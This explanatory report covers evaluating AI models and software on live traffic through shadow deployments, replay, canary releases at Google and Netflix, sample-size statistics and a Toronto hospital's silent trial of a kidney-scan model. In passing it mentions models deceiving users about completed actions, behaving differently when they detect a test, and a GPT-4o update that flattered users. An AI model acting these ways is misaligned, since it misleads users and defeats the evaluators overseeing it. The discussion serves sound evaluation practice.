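# Evaluating AI systems in live use without distorting the test or harming the service

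## Why AI systems are tested in live use, and what can go wrong

An AI service such as ChatGPT consists of a trained model and the ordinary software around it, which takes in requests, passes them to the model and returns the answers. Developers keep changing both parts after launch. They test each new version before release on prepared questions, often using dedicated machines. Many companies then continue testing on production traffic, the requests that real users send to a running service. The version under test, which may replace the one now serving users, is called the candidate model.

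Web companies have tested this way for years, mostly to find out whether a new version crashes or runs slowly. Developers of language models also want to know whether the model behaves as they intend, for instance whether it deceives users about what it has done. Alignment evaluations test this, rather than how capable the model is. They need the same scarce chips used to serve users, so a team has to work out how to get a trustworthy result without degrading the service, and which work should wait when there isn't enough computing capacity for both.

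### The path of a request

When a user asks an assistant to move a hotel booking by one day, the service first chooses which model will answer. In ChatGPT, the choice depends on the user's subscription and on how much "thinking" the user selects, and a user who reaches a usage limit may get another model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page current in late November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, from August 2025, describes an automatic router that sent each request to a fast model or a slower reasoning model, and that OpenAI kept training on signals such as users switching models by hand. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that OpenAI withdrew the router for free users and those on the $5 plan four months after launch.

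Next the service decides whether to accept the request and, if it does, sends it to one of many copies of the chosen model. The software that picks the copy works from periodic snapshots of how busy each one is. *Simulate Before You Scale* (Guhathakurta, Toslali and colleagues, 2026) explains that if several requests arrive between two snapshots, they may all go to the copy that looked idle and overload it.

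There the request joins a batch, a group of requests that the server processes together. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the entire model from memory. Serving one request at a time would waste the chip, as *GAUSS* (2026) points out, but the requests in a batch share each reading. After every token, finished requests leave the batch and waiting ones take their places.

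In this arrangement, one user's request can affect another's. A step lasts as long as its slowest part, so one user's very long document delays everyone else in the batch. When memory fills up, the server suspends some requests and later redoes part of their work. Guhathakurta and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop, in which the repeated work adds to the server's load and so worsens the memory shortage. The other requests in a batch can even change the wording of an answer by causing small differences in rounding.

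To move the booking, the model writes a command. The surrounding software runs it against the hotel's reservation system and returns the result, which the model reads before continuing. Long tasks may need hundreds of these exchanges. After the user gets the answer, the service writes a log, which may hold the conversation, the time taken, any errors, and whether the user rated the reply or asked again. Logs supply material for later tests and sometimes for training, but engineers cannot always read them. When Anthropic investigated a run of quality problems in Claude in 2025, its own privacy controls hindered the work, according to a company statement that the software developer Willison (2025) quotes.

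### What tests before release miss

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, acknowledges that test environments never fully match production and that tests probably do not cover every scenario. Tests of language models can also differ from live use in their inputs, because developers often write or select prompts that are likely to provoke a failure. Such prompts suit stress testing, but *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, argues that they give little idea of how often the failure will occur in ordinary use. Ordinary use also changes with the seasons, the news and each new tool the service connects to. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang (2025) had 800 real users put benchmark and other questions to ChatGPT and Gemini from their own accounts, and found that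 personalisation could make a model answer the same question differently than it did without a user's history.

The serving software is another source of error. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same models, with the same settings and on the same type of chip, on five popular serving programs and a reference program. One small reasoning model scored 78.5% on a set of school mathematics problems with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama, a gap of 16.6 points. That was the extreme case; without Ollama, the spread for this model on this test was about five points, and several other models' scores on the test hardly changed between programs. But the choice of program also changed the same model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts by 8.9 points, so a safety result from one program may not hold on another. The main experiments processed one request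 at a time, so load did not cause these differences.

Commercial services show similar differences. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 providers' endpoints for one open model, gpt-oss-120B, and found that scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, differed by up to 9.5 points. That is about three of the competition's thirty problems, so chance may explain some of the difference. Chance seems less likely to explain the difference in speed, as the slowest responses took 2.9 times as long at one endpoint as at another.

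People also change what they ask once they have seen what a system can do. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) randomly gave 1,893 participants either DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3 and asked them to reproduce a target picture over at least ten attempts. DALL-E 3 users produced closer copies. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3, only 51% of that improvement appeared. The rest came from users adapting their prompts to the newer model. These are old image models, and the split could be quite different in a chat service.

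*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) formalizes the general point using π₁, the distribution of users' first prompts in a conversation, and πₜ, the distribution of their prompts at turn t. π₁ depends only on the users, but for t ≥ 2, πₜ also depends on the model's earlier replies. A fixed list of test prompts, however realistic, therefore cannot reproduce those later turns for a model that nobody has used yet.

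### Four ways of testing on real traffic

In a shadow deployment, the service copies live requests to the new system, but users see only the old system's answers. Hospitals call this a silent trial. Replay does the same with stored requests, so the tester can choose when to run it. A canary release first gives the change to a small share of users or servers and compares them with the control population, which stays on the old version. An A/B test randomly assigns users to two versions and compares the outcomes.

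| Method | Who sees the candidate's answers | What it can measure | What it cannot measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shadow deployment | Testers only | Speed, errors and content of replies to current requests | How users react to those replies |
| Replay | Testers only | How often the candidate misbehaves on past requests | Users' reactions; performance under live load |
| Canary release | A small share of users | Crashes, delays and other frequent faults | Rare faults; slow changes in users' habits |
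| A/B test | Users whom chance assigns to the candidate | Effects on what users do | Harms that the chosen outcomes do not register |

Cloud providers sell shadow deployment as a standard feature. AWS's *Shadow tests* recommends it for comparing response times and error rates before a switch, and customers can keep or discard the candidate's responses. Replay is more flexible, since testers can run it when chips are idle. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, take a past conversation up to one of the user's messages and have the candidate write the next reply. The limit that Jahani and colleagues found applies to both methods, because the old model's answers shaped the conversation up to that point.

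Canary releases risk some harm to users to test a change in live use. Google attributes most of its incidents to changes in software or configuration. In its example, if a faulty version fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, the service as a whole fails only 1% of requests. Google regards canarying as effectively an A/B test, and the two differ mostly in purpose. According to *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), canaries compare quality, delay and cost, while A/B tests measure effects on the business.

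A/B tests take time and expose more people to the change, so teams would like to skip them when a laboratory evaluation is enough to decide. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives the conditions for doing so. Let X be the measured difference in the evaluation score and τ the change's true effect on the outcome the team cares about. The team may release the change without an A/B test only if P(τ ≤ 0 | X = x) ≤ α, where α is the highest risk of error it will accept. It may drop the change without an A/B test only if P(τ > 0 | X = x) ≤ α. Otherwise, it runs the A/B test.

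The team can learn these probabilities only from past changes for which it measured both quantities. It cannot get them from evidence that the evaluation's grader agrees with human judges. In 183 past experiments from Upworthy, a website that tested rival headlines on its readers, evaluation results were only weakly related to outcomes, and Schultzberg's rule sent every change to an A/B test. Headlines are very different from model updates, so this result does not show how well evaluations work at an AI company. A team that starts skipping A/B tests stops collecting the evidence that justified skipping them, so Schultzberg would still test a random fraction of the changes that pass.

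### Harming the service and spoiling the test

A test can harm the service by taking its capacity. Shadowing all traffic with a model of the same size roughly doubles the computing bill, and even measurement tools that don't touch the model can overload a system. On December 11, 2024, OpenAI installed a new program to collect measurements from its server clusters. The program caused every machine in each cluster to send resource-intensive requests to the software that administers the cluster, and the load from these requests grew with the cluster's size. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* reports that all the company's services were degraded or unavailable between 3:16 and 7:38 p.m. Engineers had seen no problem when they tried the program on a trial cluster, because the trouble arose only in clusters above a certain size.

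Marking test requests as low priority lets an overloaded service refuse or delay them, which is called load shedding, but this helps less than one might expect. Guhathakurta and colleagues found that the default software in one widely used platform accepts all requests until the cluster is nearly full. By then, low-priority requests are already in the queues and slowing down the urgent ones.

Live tests can also harm users directly, either by exposing them to a bad candidate in a canary release or an A/B test, or through side effects. If a shadow candidate had live access to the hotel's reservation system, it might move the booking a second time. Google warns that artificial requests to a billing system could charge real credit cards.

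The service can also distort the test. The general term for this is interference, which means any effect of one version, test or user on the results measured for another. A candidate on a lightly loaded server looks faster than it is. A shadow candidate that shares a cache (a store of recent results) with the live system may also look faster than it is, because it can find answers that the live system has just put there. In a canary release, a user's first request may go to the new version and the second to the old one. The first answer may change what the user asks next, so that the control population no longer shows what the old version does alone.

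Other experiments running at the same time can also obscure a change's effect. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, but large services do not always keep their tests separate. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026) describes a search-ranking project whose improvements entered a live A/B test together with many other changes, so the test could not isolate the project's contribution.

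Measures that protect the service often weaken the test. Testing at night spares users but misses faults that appear only under heavy load. Cutting a candidate off from live tools prevents accidental hotel bookings, but the tester no longer learns how the candidate would have responded to a real reply from the hotel.

### Looking for rare misbehaviour

Live testing is harder for an alignment evaluation than for a check of speed or error rates, partly because alignment failures are rare. If a version fails on 20% of requests, a team will almost certainly see a failure within the first twenty. Williams and colleagues count misbehaviour per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one reply by the model. At a rate of 10 per 100,000, a sample of 10,000 turns has more than a one-in-three chance of containing no misbehaviour. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate at the usual 5% significance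 threshold, a team would need about 235,000 turns from each version, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a test of one million.

Somebody also has to recognise the failure. A crashed request produces an error code, but a false claim that a booking was completed looks like any other reply. Companies mostly use other language models as graders, and these also make mistakes. If the true failure rate is 10 per 100,000 turns and the grader wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other turns, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every 10 real cases. Comparing two versions does not necessarily cancel the error. Schultzberg shows that a grader with equal accuracy on both versions only rescales the difference between them, but that unequal accuracy can reverse it. Suppose the old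 model misbehaves 10 times and the candidate 12 times, and the grader catches 90% of the old model's cases but only 60% of the candidate's. The grader will count 9 cases for the old model and about 7 for the candidate, so the candidate will look better even though it is worse.

Finally, a language model may behave differently when it detects a test, whereas a server takes the same time to process a test request as an identical real one. In that case, a low rate of misbehaviour in the test does not show how the model behaves when it treats a situation as real, and a larger sample from the same test will not show this either.

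## Canary releases at Google and Netflix

Canary releases of ordinary server software are among the simplest live tests to interpret because they largely avoid the problems of grading and test detection that complicate alignment evaluations. Engineers at Google and Netflix have published a good deal about how their canary releases work and where they go wrong.

### Google's Canary Analysis Service

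Google assesses canary releases with a shared program, the Canary Analysis Service (CAS). Davidovič and Beyer report in *Canary Analysis Service* (2018) that CAS was evaluating hundreds of thousands of changes a day, including new program versions, new settings and new data sets. Davidovič developed CAS, so this is an insider's account.

CAS only observes, while a separate rollout tool installs the change on part of the service, such as a few of the processes that run a web server, and may check that they start properly. The tool then sends CAS a request that specifies this canary population, a control population from the rest of the service, and the period over which to compare them. How finely a team can divide the service depends on the change. A new version of an application can go to individual processes, but a kernel update has to go to whole machines because all the processes on a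 machine share one operating-system kernel.

If the request gives no end time, CAS sets one. A longer test delays the release, while a shorter one may collect too little data. In practice, CAS needs at least five minutes of data. It fetches a series of measurements from each population and applies a statistical test to each pair. For example, it might test whether the canary crashes significantly more often than the control, or whether the two hold about the same amount of data in memory. A change to a front end (the part that receives users' requests) can also cause trouble in the back end (the servers behind it), so a team can add a second comparison between back-end servers that take traffic from the canary and those that take traffic from the old version.

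If any check fails, the release fails. CAS returns PASS, FAIL or NONE (inconclusive). The rollout tool then continues the rollout, reverses the change or alerts an engineer. CAS gives no p-value or confidence score, because each rollout tool would then need its own rule for acting on it.

If one failed check is enough to fail a release, false alarms become likely when there are many checks. With twelve independent checks, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a harmless release would fail 46% of the time (1 − 0.95¹²). Google suggests a dozen metrics at most, and Davidovič and Beyer found that a few good ones usually work much better than many. CAS also learns from past releases which checks tend to fail for a given program, and it ignores those failures. But if engineers keep retrying a release with a real fault, CAS will eventually treat the fault as normal.

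These checks test whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control. CAS does not judge whether the canary is healthy in absolute terms, which would require a sensible limit for every metric of every service at every time of day. If a network problem made both versions fail 3% of requests, an absolute limit of 1% would block a harmless release, whereas the comparison would show no difference. The same limit would pass a release that raised failures from 0.1% to 0.5%. The comparison also fits the decision better, since the team is choosing between the new version and the old one.

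Relative tests are unreliable when a metric is normally close to zero, because even a few errors are then a large percentage increase. They also miss problems that affect both populations equally, so Google advises teams to watch absolute limits as well.

### Exposure and sample size

If a canary receives a fraction f of the traffic, and the change makes a fraction e of its requests fail, the failure rate of the whole service rises by f × e. In Google's example, this is 0.05 × 0.20, or one percentage point. If the service receives R requests per second and the rollback happens after T seconds, R × f × e × T requests fail. Giving the canary a small share of the traffic protects users but also makes the fault harder to detect, because a 1% error rate across the whole service may be hard to tell from ordinary noise. The monitoring therefore has to report errors separately for the canary and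 the rest of the service.

A small canary also collects data slowly. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of requests, n, that a team needs from each of two equal groups:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the old version's failure rate and p₁ is the failure rate the team wants to detect in the new version. z₁ depends on the risk of a false alarm the team accepts, and z₂ on the chance it wants of catching a real fault. For a 5% risk and an 80% chance, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. Because the difference between the failure rates is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many requests.

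If a service handles 100 requests a second and normally fails 0.1% of them, the team needs about 23,500 requests from each group to detect a doubling to 0.2% (7.85 × (0.000999 + 0.001996) / 0.001²). A 1% canary receives one request a second, so collecting that many takes about six and a half hours.

| New version's failure rate | Requests needed per group | Time with a 1% canary | Time with a 5% canary | Time with a 25% canary |
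| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 32 | 32 seconds | 6 seconds | 1 second |
| 0.2% | 23,500 | 6.5 hours | 1.3 hours | 16 minutes |
| 0.11% | 1.65 million | 19 days | 3.8 days | 18 hours |

These numbers are somewhat too favorable. The formula is only approximate for samples as small as 32, and it treats requests as independent, although requests from one user or one server tend to fail together.

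A smaller canary doesn't reduce the number of extra failures when the failure rate doubles. The test needs 23,500 requests to the new version whatever its share of traffic, so about 23 extra requests fail whether the test takes 16 minutes with a 25% canary or 6.5 hours with a 1% canary. Small canaries are useful against severe faults, where the delay before anyone can act matters more than the sample size. If CAS waits five minutes for data, a version that fails 20% of requests will fail about 60 with a 1% canary, 1,500 with a 25% canary and 6,000 if everyone receives it. This supports the staged approach that Google recommends, in which a small first canary is used to check only for crashes and failed requests, and a larger one follows.

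Frequent releases limit how long each canary can run. A team that releases twenty times a day and runs one canary at a time has at most 72 minutes for each, which is not quite enough to detect the doubling with a 5% canary.

Engineers also tend to look at the results before the sample is complete, but the formula assumes a single test at the end. If they test at ten evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, the risk of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022), by researchers at Netflix, describes sequential tests, which keep the risk at its stated level however often engineers check the results.

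### How the comparison gets contaminated

More data will not help if the two populations differ for some reason other than the change. This problem is crudest when a team replaces the old version everywhere and compares the service with its own past. After a Monday release, this may mean comparing a working day with a weekend. A milder form can affect a canary that runs alongside its control. If the metric is errors over the past hour and the canary has run for only 30 minutes, a fault from before the canary started can make it fail.

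Even when both versions run at once, their servers differ. A newly started server has an empty cache, so at first it must fetch everything from slower storage. Duftler and Graff, in *Performing Automated Canary Analysis Across a Diverse Set of Cloud Platforms*, say that an application may behave erratically for its first five to fifteen minutes. If the control servers have been running for days, a good canary can look worse simply because it started recently. Machines also differ in their kernels, the other programs they run and how busy their part of the network is, so one overloaded machine may decide the result of a canary with three servers.

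Shared back ends are harder to deal with. If the canary sends inefficient queries to a database that both versions use, the database slows down for both, and the comparison may show almost no difference. The canary can even look better than the control. Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, describe outages of this kind at CloudKitchens, which processes restaurant orders. A release had changed some data to a format that the old version could not read, so errors rose in the control population and the canary looked healthier. CloudKitchens now also tracks its most important operations end to end across all the services involved.

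Retries can also hide a fault. When a request to a canary fails, the user's device often tries again, and ordinary load balancing will probably send the second attempt to the old version, where it succeeds. Tucker explains in *A Sticky Situation* that Netflix therefore developed "sticky" canaries, which keep each user in the same group for the whole test, usually 45 minutes to an hour. A user who meets a fault keeps meeting it, which strengthens the signal but also increases the harm. To limit the harm, Netflix monitors how many playbacks start each second and can typically stop a bad test within two or three minutes, compared with about 20 for its traditional canaries.

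In one such test, a new service returned a list of copy-protection details in a different order from the old service. The change broke a later step, in which the device requests a licence to play the film. Devices retried and reported every failure, so the number of errors in the logs was about four times the number of lost playbacks.

Google's advice to run one canary at a time is impractical on a very large platform. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Gandalf*, count more than 300 rollouts a day on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with about 45% of server clusters receiving more than one. Their system, Gandalf, uses when and where a fault appears to work out which rollout probably caused it. It also discounts kinds of fault that occurred before the rollout. It can still identify the wrong rollout. In one case, an update deleted an important folder without any immediate effect, and Gandalf attributed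 the resulting faults to a different update that later tried to use the folder. Two versions of a recommender system can also affect each other through shared training data.

### Netflix's fresh baseline

Netflix deals with cold caches and unlike servers by starting a new control group for every canary. It judges the result with Kayenta, a tool that Netflix and Google released as open-source software in 2018. Kayenta works with a deployment program called Spinnaker, which starts two groups of servers at the same time, one running the new version and the other, the baseline, running the version already in production. The groups are the same size and receive the same amount and kind of traffic. Kayenta compares only these two groups, while the existing production servers keep running unchanged. In *Introducing Kayenta*, Google's launch announcement, Kaul and Phillips describe a typical setup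 with three servers in each group.

Both groups now start with empty caches, so the effect largely cancels. The baseline doesn't fix the problems caused by a shared database or by retries, and it makes the comparison less precise. If a 1% canary used the rest of production as its control, the control's rate would have almost no sampling error, and the team in the earlier example could detect the doubling with about 15,700 canary requests instead of 23,500. The smaller baseline is still usually better, because extra data reduces random error but doesn't remove the bias from comparing new servers with old ones.

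Kayenta tests each metric and combines the results into a weighted score from 0 to 100. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests stopping at once if a run scores below 75 and requiring at least 95 on the last run. Unlike CAS, this scheme can pass a canary with one failed metric if enough others are good. To prevent this, teams can mark a metric as critical, so that its failure sets the whole score to zero.

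Canary analysis takes time because it needs many measurements of each metric. Spinnaker's advice is to collect at least 50 per metric and to begin with a three-hour canary, judged every hour. Duftler and Graff put the minimum at about 45, which at one measurement a minute means exposing users to the new version for 45 minutes, plus any warm-up. Netflix was trying to shorten this by measuring every five or ten seconds. That should work for a busy service, but with little traffic it mostly divides the same few requests into smaller and noisier measurements.

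In a small service, a canary release can also expose a large share of users to a fault. In Duftler and Graff's example, six production servers run alongside three baseline and three canary servers, so a bad canary could affect 25% of users. At CloudKitchens, a service with two servers reached the same 25% with only one canary server. The company solved this by setting each group's share of traffic directly, regardless of the number of servers.

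A team can check the canary setup with an A/A test, which puts the same version in both groups. The analysis should pass that version. If it doesn't, Duftler and Graff say the metrics are probably poor indicators of health, although the existing version may also have an unnoticed fault. Davidovich and Chamley (2019), in *Canary analysis*, advise also testing a deliberately broken version to make sure the analysis fails it.

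Netflix began testing new catalogue data on real users after an outage that its code canaries had missed because no code had changed. An engineer's manual fix during an earlier incident had emptied a data feed for some titles, and playback failed. *The Data Canary* (Amados, 2026) describes the system Netflix then built, which has two permanent groups of servers, one on the current data and the other on the new data. The engineers rejected shadow traffic because copied requests to the catalogue could not show whether a film would then play. To test the system, they corrupted data on purpose, with about 0.2% of global traffic passing through the test and staff standing by. The system detected the problem in 2.5 to 4 minutes, while Netflix's usual canary analysis needs 30 to 60 minutes.

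The canary group in these tests had ten times as many errors as the baseline. A small effect would be much harder to find in a ten-minute window. Amados acknowledges that the design gives up some statistical confidence for speed.

### What companies say canaries catch

Most of the published numbers come from people who built or promote the tools, and it is hard to know what would have happened without them. The CAS team considered letting a sample of failed releases through to measure the damage, but concluded that the severity of an outage depends on too many other factors. Instead, it studied large outages that CAS could have prevented but didn't, and usually added the missing feature. Davidovič and Beyer say that CAS has probably prevented hundreds of outages serious enough for a formal review and that groups not using it have noticeably more of them. They give no rates, and the groups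 may differ in other ways.

Waze, the navigation company, estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users notice. Davidovich and Chamley's post, which reports this estimate, promotes Google's tools and does not explain the calculation. CloudKitchens says that its canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025, 82% more than in the previous quarter. The number of canary releases grew by only 28%, so improvements to the tool probably account for much of the increase. Dauginis and Chen concede that an early version caused many unnecessary rollbacks. The company now tracks false alarms, partly by having a language model classify releases, but Dauginis and Chen do not publish the rate.

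Azure's figures are more detailed, though most of the paper's authors worked at Microsoft. In eight months of 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in the software that hosts customers' virtual machines. About one alarm in thirteen was false (92.4% precision). Li and colleagues also report 100% recall (the share of real faults caught), but by this they mean that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage, so smaller faults could have escaped without affecting the figure.

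For the services that manage the virtual machines, Gandalf raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real problems. It therefore caught 37 of 39 real problems, which is a recall of about 95% by the usual definition. The paper reports 99.8%, which looks more like the share of all 1,200 or so rollouts that Gandalf did not wrongly approve. Even the lower figure is good, and it comes from a system that monitors rollouts for much longer than a normal canary does.

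### What a canary cannot see

Some faults take longer to appear than the canary lasts. Azure updated the software that connects its machines to the network, and the update left old firmware on one kind of hardware alongside a new driver. Machines crashed between 24 and 72 hours later, so a three-hour canary would have missed the fault. Gandalf caught it because it checks the first hour quickly and also analyses a 30-day window. The longer window brings back the problem of overlapping changes, since other updates were reaching the same clusters during that time.

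The canary misses rare harms because it receives too few requests. In three hours, a 1% canary of the example service would handle only 10,800 requests, so a harm that occurs once in 100,000 would probably not appear.

A larger canary does not help if nothing triggers the fault during the rollout. On June 12, 2025, many Google Cloud products began returning errors because of code that the company had started to release on May 29. According to Google's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), the code went out region by region, but the faulty part would run only after a certain kind of policy change. Nobody made such a change during the rollout. New data eventually triggered the fault, as it had in Netflix's outage.

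A canary also misses problems in anything that nobody measures. If a release accidentally deletes one of a service's functions, the canary produces no measurements for it, and CloudKitchens found that its analysis then had nothing to compare. When Tucker spoke in 2021, Netflix had good monitoring of playback but not of sign-ups, so it did not run sticky canaries on the sign-up services. Averages can also hide harm, because a release may leave the mean response time unchanged while making the slowest responses much slower.

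This gap includes most of what an alignment evaluation of a language model is meant to find. Also measuring users' reactions does not necessarily close it. For example, OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o did well in its live test but turned out to flatter users.

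## A hospital's silent trial of a model that reads kidney scans

A canary release always exposes somebody to the new version. Hospitals are reluctant to do this with a model that could influence decisions about surgery, so some begin with a silent trial, in which doctors do not see the model's predictions. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, where a model that had done well in development failed almost completely on new patients.

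### The trial and the repair

The model reads ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of one or both kidneys caused by poor urine drainage. Some cases resolve without treatment, while others need an operation to relieve an obstruction. To tell them apart, doctors usually repeat the ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and some infants also have a more invasive test with a catheter and a radioactive tracer. A model that could recognise obstruction from an early scan might spare some infants these tests and get others to surgery sooner.

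Kwong and colleagues started with 1,643 kidney examinations from 294 patients, counting a kidney again at each visit. They classed 187 of these as obstructed because the patient eventually had surgery. They kept a random fifth of the data for testing and measured accuracy mainly by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher score than a randomly chosen unobstructed one, with ties counting as half:

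AUROC = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

Here s₁ is the score of the obstructed kidney and s₀ is the score of the unobstructed one. A perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold above which the model flags a kidney, but sensitivity and specificity do. Sensitivity is the share of obstructed kidneys that the model flags, and specificity is the share of unobstructed kidneys that it doesn't flag. Because missing an obstruction would be especially harmful, the team set the threshold to give a sensitivity of about 90%.

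The silent trial ran from August to December 2020. Doctors treated their patients as usual, while a separate research team ran the model on the images from each visit and later recorded which patients the surgeons had decided to operate on.

| Test of the image-only model | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random fifth of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial (523 examinations) | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
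| First silent trial, images saved again as JPEG files | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial (711 examinations), after retraining | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged every kidney. The uncertainty interval for its AUROC ran from 0.50 to 0.50. Random scores would have produced a wider interval, so the model had probably given nearly every image the same score.

The team suspected three causes. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old compared with 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side (42% compared with 36%). The new images were also PNG files, which keep every pixel, while the original ones were JPEG files, which discard some detail to save space. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. Saving the new images as JPEG files before the model read them raised it to 0.84,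 with no new training data. The paper lists all three differences as problems that the trial uncovered, but its results suggest that the file format was by far the most important.

The repaired model ranked kidneys well but still flagged about three quarters of the unobstructed ones, because the old threshold no longer suited the data. Kwong and colleagues then added the first trial's images to the training data and retrained the model. Those images could no longer serve as an independent test, so the team ran a second silent trial on 202 patients. With 75 obstructed and 636 unobstructed examinations, the final sensitivity and specificity imply about 74 correct flags and 305 false ones, so only about one flag in five was right. But of the roughly 330 examinations without a flag, only about one was of an obstructed kidney. The model therefore looks more useful for deciding which infants can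 skip further tests than for deciding who needs surgery.

The evidence for particular groups is weaker than the percentages suggest. The model caught 100% of the obstructed kidneys in girls, but that was only six kidneys. The analysis also treated repeated scans of the same kidney as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

In a clinic, doctors would soon have noticed a tool that flagged every infant, but a fall in AUROC to 0.75 would have been much harder to notice. A silent trial of this size could have detected either problem.

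### How a shadow deployment works

The Toronto team ran its model by hand, alongside the clinic. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes software that automates the process at Stanford. When a clinician clicks a button, for instance to order a laboratory test, the record system sends the patient's identifier to a separate server. The software there fetches the patient's current data, runs the model and stores the prediction with the time and the data it was based on. It normally also returns the result to the clinician, but not during a silent trial.

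The live system should send the copy without waiting for a reply, so that a slow or broken candidate cannot delay anyone. If the candidate falls behind, the simplest protection is to drop some copies. Most of the dropped copies will come from busy periods, though, so the results will underrepresent those periods.

The candidate must also receive its data in the same form as in real use. Stanford trained its models on a research database several processing steps removed from the live records, so the software has to translate between the two. A mistake in that translation could do the same damage as the wrong image format did in Toronto. A silent trial can also reveal that researchers chose their training patients badly. They may have excluded patients because of facts that emerge only after the model has to make its prediction, and a live model cannot exclude those patients.

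Next, the team has to keep the model's outputs away from anyone who might act on them. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends keeping them out of the medical record. A British study of chest X-rays, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, hid its model's outputs from radiologists and other clinicians and reviewed those outputs afterwards. Because the outputs could not affect care, governance teams within NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, were able to approve the work as an evaluation of the service.

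A silent trial has to hide the software's answer and block any other actions the software can take. Stanford's system, for example, can write scores into patient lists, send messages to doctors and interrupt an order with an alert. With a language model that uses tools, such as the one that moves the hotel booking, the tester can either stop it just before it makes the change, which cuts the test short, or give it a fake confirmation.

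The copy also needs its own hardware, or it will slow down the live system. Stanford runs its models outside the record system, but each silent prediction still queries the live records and so adds some load. A team may also want to test the hardware itself, and AWS lets customers shadow their current model on a different type of machine. A team that doesn't need to measure speed under live load can use stored requests instead, as OpenAI does when it replays real conversations with unreleased models.

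Finally, the team waits for the true outcomes. At Stanford, a scheduled program looks up each patient's outcome and attaches it to the stored prediction. If the model predicts readmission within 30 days, the program must wait at least 30 days to score the prediction. In Toronto, an infant who had surgery after the researchers collected outcomes would count as unobstructed. The decision to operate also depends partly on surgeons' judgement and families' wishes. Most chatbot replies are not followed by an event that shows whether they were right, which is one reason companies rely on graders.

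Corbin and colleagues silently tested 12 models that predict laboratory results and found that performance on live data differed from the estimates based on historical data. They recommend basing the final deployment decision on the silent trial's figures where possible.

Published evidence on medical AI after development remains scarce. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, screened 628 records from four databases and found only 18 empirical studies that met their criteria. The studies varied in kind, and only a few resembled the Toronto trial. The search left out hospitals' internal reports, so it may have missed much practical experience. El Arab and colleagues also cite a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found inconsistent terms and reporting in silent trials and no formal guidance on how to run them.

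According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a silent trial can show whether the inputs arrive reliably, how long predictions take and how many alerts staff would receive. Even a well-run silent trial cannot measure the most important effects, which are whether the alerts change what clinicians do and whether they help patients. Measuring those requires a study in which clinicians see the alerts.

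### When doctors act on the warnings

A model's accuracy becomes harder to measure once clinicians see its predictions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra treatment, and the model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. In a silent trial, nobody acts on the flags. In live use, doctors treat all 200 flagged patients and prevent 40 of the 80 deteriorations.

| | Silent trial | Live use |
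| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged patients who do not | 120 | 160 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Precision (share of flags that prove right) | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The model has not changed, but 40 of its correct warnings now count as false alarms. If treatment prevents a fraction q of the deteriorations among flagged patients, precision falls from P to P(1 − q) and sensitivity falls from S to S(1 − q)/(1 − Sq). With a perfect treatment, both would fall to zero. Lenert and colleagues warned in 2019 that predictive models could become victims of their own success in this way.

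The total number of deteriorations also falls, from 100 to 60, but this does not prove that the model helped. The hospital would record the same numbers if the treatment did nothing and a less accurate model were reading scans from healthier patients.

Real alerts do change treatment. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, give the example of a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians who received its alerts ordered antibiotics sooner and more often, and other researchers found that the system reduced deaths in hospital. Treatment can also spoil the measurement of other models, according to a study described in the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*

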